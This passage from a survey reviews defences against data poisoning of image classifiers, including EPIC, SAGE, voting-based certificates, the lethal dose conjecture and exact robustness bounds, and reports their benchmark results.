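To save computation, EPIC compares gradients only at the input to the last layer. In tests with the benchmark's settings and a perturbation size of 8, it cut gradient matching's success rate from 45 to 1 percent against networks trained from scratch, but test accuracy also fell from 94.95 to 90.26 percent. With a frozen feature extractor, it cut bullseye polytope's success rate from 86 to 1 percent without reducing accuracy.

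Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows their defence, EPIC, but they tested it on poisoned datasets that other researchers had already published. An attacker who knew about EPIC would try to make effective poisons that cluster together. Yang and colleagues argue that this would take too much computation, and they leave the choice of suitable base images for later work.

### Training that tolerates poisons

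Some defences leave the data alone and change how the network learns from it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) proposes making poisons during training and adding them to the batches, so the network learns to classify correctly despite them. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a training method developed for privacy. It shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length to that length, so a poison can move the parameters only a little at each step, and then adds random noise. The method halved the damage from random wrong labels and stopped a targeted attack with one poison, but it did little against a strong availability attack that they considered unrealistic.

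The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for gradient matching at a perturbation size of 8, against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups using the network's internal values and discards the smaller group.

| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.48% | 15 min |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | 21% | 91.86% | 2 h 25 min |
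| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.20% | 31 min |
| Shortened, noisy gradients | 2% | 70.34% | 16 min |
| Training on poisons, weakest setting | 4% | 91.48% | 1 h 53 min |
| Training on poisons, strongest setting | 0% | 87.97% | 2 h 26 min |
| EPIC, 10 percent representatives | 2.7% | 90.92% | 22 min |
| EPIC, 30 percent representatives | 1.0% | 87.03% | 17 min |

The defences differed more at a perturbation size of 16, where the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time without a defence. With training on poisons, it still succeeded 35 percent of the time at the weakest setting, and only the strongest setting stopped it. EPIC with 20 percent representatives also reduced the success rate to zero, with slightly higher accuracy.

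### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

SAGE, the defence that Han and colleagues published in 2026, assumes that an expert has inspected a few training examples and labelled each as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10 they used 22, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. That is far too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE only compares images. It uses a feature extractor trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. The suspicion score of a training image *i* is a weighted average over the verified examples *j*:

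$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the two images' features, *g*ⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ sets how strongly the nearest examples dominate. SAGE discards images that score 0.5 or more. With τ at 13, close to a value that Han and colleagues report, an image with similarity 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images scores 0.83, so SAGE discards it. If its similarity to the clean images were 0.8, it would score 0.27 and SAGE would keep it.

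Han and colleagues tested feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching at perturbation sizes of 8, 16 and 22. The attacks' success rates ranged from 15 to 100 percent without a defense and from 0 to 5 percent with the SAGE defense. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons and discarded no more than 2 percent of the training set. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisons and reduced bullseye polytope's success rate from 30 to 10 percent.

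The same tests show how much training data a defence can discard to get a low attack success rate. Against gradient matching at size 8, EPIC removed about 39 percent of the training images but only 58 of the 500 poisons. Removing that many images at random would have removed nearly 200 poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 75 to 10 percent, perhaps because the 58 included the few poisons the attack depended on.

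Another explanation is that the defended networks trained differently. At size 8, the nearest-neighbour filter removed only about 205 of 50,000 images, 19 of them poisons, yet attack success fell to 10 percent and test accuracy dropped from 94.9 to 89.7 percent. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy. SAGE also lowered accuracy by about 5 points in this setting, and that drop is just as hard to attribute to the images it removed. Some of the reduction in attack success for every defence may therefore come from something other than filtering.

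The main practical difficulty with SAGE is obtaining the two verified poisons. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of poisons that kept their correct labels. The verified poisons also came from the same attack as the ones SAGE had to find. An attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that two of them would be little help in finding the rest, though the poisons would then be somewhat less effective. Han and colleagues did not test such an attacker, and they make no claim about one who knows the verified examples in advance.

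### Certificates from voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how many models any training example can influence. The owner divides the training set into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on each test input. The owner assigns each example to a part using a hash, a number computed from that example alone. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote. Training must also be deterministic, so the owner sorts each part's examples and fixes the random seeds.

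Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, 150 for "dog" and 100 for "cat". Each model that switches from dog to cat narrows the gap of 50 by 2, so after 25 switches the vote is tied at 125 each. The system breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in its list. If that is dog, the prediction survives 25 switches and changes at the 26th. If it is cat, the tie already changes the prediction, so only 24 switches are safe. In general, if class *c* wins with *n*_c votes, the number of changes that cannot alter the prediction is at least

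$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where the term 𝟙[*c*′ < *c*] is 1 if the rival class comes earlier in the list and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The altered image may have a different pixel sum and move to another part, which changes the training data of two models. A certificate of 25 therefore covers 25 added images but only 12 altered ones.

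### Why the attacker's knowledge drops out

The certificate is calculated for the worst case, in which every model whose data the attacker touches switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. An attacker who knows the hash function, the seeds, all the weights and the target can do no more than that. The guarantee covers every training set within the stated number of changes, including sets with obvious perturbations and wrong labels, so it depends only on how many examples the attacker can change, whether they found the changes by exact gradients or by luck.

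The certificate holds even if the owner has never seen the clean data. If the poisoned set differs from the clean one by no more changes than the certificate computed on the poisoned set allows, training on the clean set would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, since the certificate guarantees only that poisoning didn't change it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, assuming that the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data.

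An owner who relies on a certificate has to estimate the attacker's budget. This may be easier than guessing what the attacker knows, because the owner can check how many examples came from each source. But a few expired web domains can give an attacker control of far more images than any certificate below covers.

### What the guarantee costs

Each model is less accurate because it trains on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi's results show the trade-off. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

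| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

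On CIFAR-10, protection against four altered images lowers accuracy from the usual 95 percent or so to 70 percent. The benchmark's attackers alter 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. A certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so certifying against 1,000 changes would take at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 images. The real number of poisons needed to flip a prediction may be much larger than the certificate, since an attacker is unlikely to change a model's vote with every poison.

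The certificate is much larger when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn features from all the images. On CIFAR-10, this version covered 392 changed labels at 89 percent accuracy, but it does not protect against perturbed images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the general version by training several models on each example.

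### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, asked how much protection any defence could give. Take a test input *x*₀ with correct class *y*₀, and let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method classifies *x*₀ correctly with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for any learning method *f* and any training set *D* of *N* examples, an attacker has a way *T* of changing the data such that

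$$\Pr\big[f_{T(D)}(x_0)=y_0\big]\le\frac{1}{\text{number of classes}}\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}\,\big|T(D)-D\big|\le\Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

The vertical bars count insertions and deletions, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn and the training set has 50,000, then on the order of 50 changes should defeat any defence. Intuitively, a random sample of 1,000 examples from that training set would contain one poison on average, so it would no longer reliably teach the task.

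Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three simplified settings. In the easiest, each class has a single kind of input, and the learner only has to learn which label goes with which kind. With ten classes, this takes on the order of ten examples. An attacker who swaps two classes' labels throughout the training set changes about a fifth of it. No learner can detect the swap, because the result looks exactly like clean data in which the two classes have each other's names. In another setting, inputs share no information with one another, so the learner has to memorise them. In the last, each class forms a round cloud of points, and an input almost equally distant from two cloud centres takes more clean data to classify and fewer poisons to flip, much as in the toy example with two class centres.

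If the conjecture is true, voting is the best possible defence up to a constant factor. The owner can split the data into parts of about *n* examples, just enough for the most data-efficient learner, and train about *N*/*n* models. If these models favour the right class by a clear margin, the certified number of changes is a fixed fraction of *N*/*n*. A learner that needs less data therefore gives a better defence. Wang and colleagues used ready-made augmentation policies to train each model on less data without losing accuracy, which doubled the certified number of changes on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs.

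The conjecture concerns an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can freely replace examples, including their labels. It does not address whether a defence could tolerate more changes from an attacker who knows less or can only perturb images slightly. It also considers each test input separately. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may therefore overestimate the damage availability attacks can do, because poisons that change the prediction on one test input may not affect another, and a single set of poisons may be unable to change both.

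### Measuring a dataset's robustness

An owner who doesn't want to train an ensemble can ask how many changes it would take to flip a prediction under ordinary training. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies this for linear classifiers with two classes. The attacker can change only labels and knows only that the victim's model is linear. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the class the attacker wants. In one example, changing the labels of two handwritten 0s was enough for a linear classifier to classify another 0 as a 4.

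They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as datasets grow. They therefore computed upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, they added many copies of the target with the wrong label, trained a classifier, and counted the original examples it misclassified. For the lower bound, they divided the data into parts, solved each part exactly, and added up the answers. Any set of label changes that works for the whole dataset must also work within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true number.

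The bounds were far apart. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1 to about 31 percent of the training examples, and on 11 of them the average lower bound was less than one label. The upper bound doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. On the handwritten digits it averaged about 11 of 1,404 labels, but when Gupta and colleagues changed those labels and retrained, the target received the class the attacker wanted only 17 percent of the time. The lower bound guarantees protection only if the owner's classifier fits all its training labels, which linear classifiers often don't.

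Sosnin and colleagues calculated the exact worst-case damage under ordinary training by writing the permitted changes, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem with both continuous and whole-number variables. A solver searches for the most damaging attack while proving an upper limit on the damage. The answer is exact when the damage from the worst attack found equals that limit. If time runs out first, the limit is still valid but may be higher than the true worst case.

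So far this works only for very small models. Sosnin and colleagues used a single linear layer with at most 10 input features and between 80 and 320 training examples, and gave the solver an hour. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver proved its answer exact only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible attacks, since there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four points out of 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Earlier methods that compute looser limits can handle larger models, but on these small datasets they could not guarantee that even one test prediction would stay correct.
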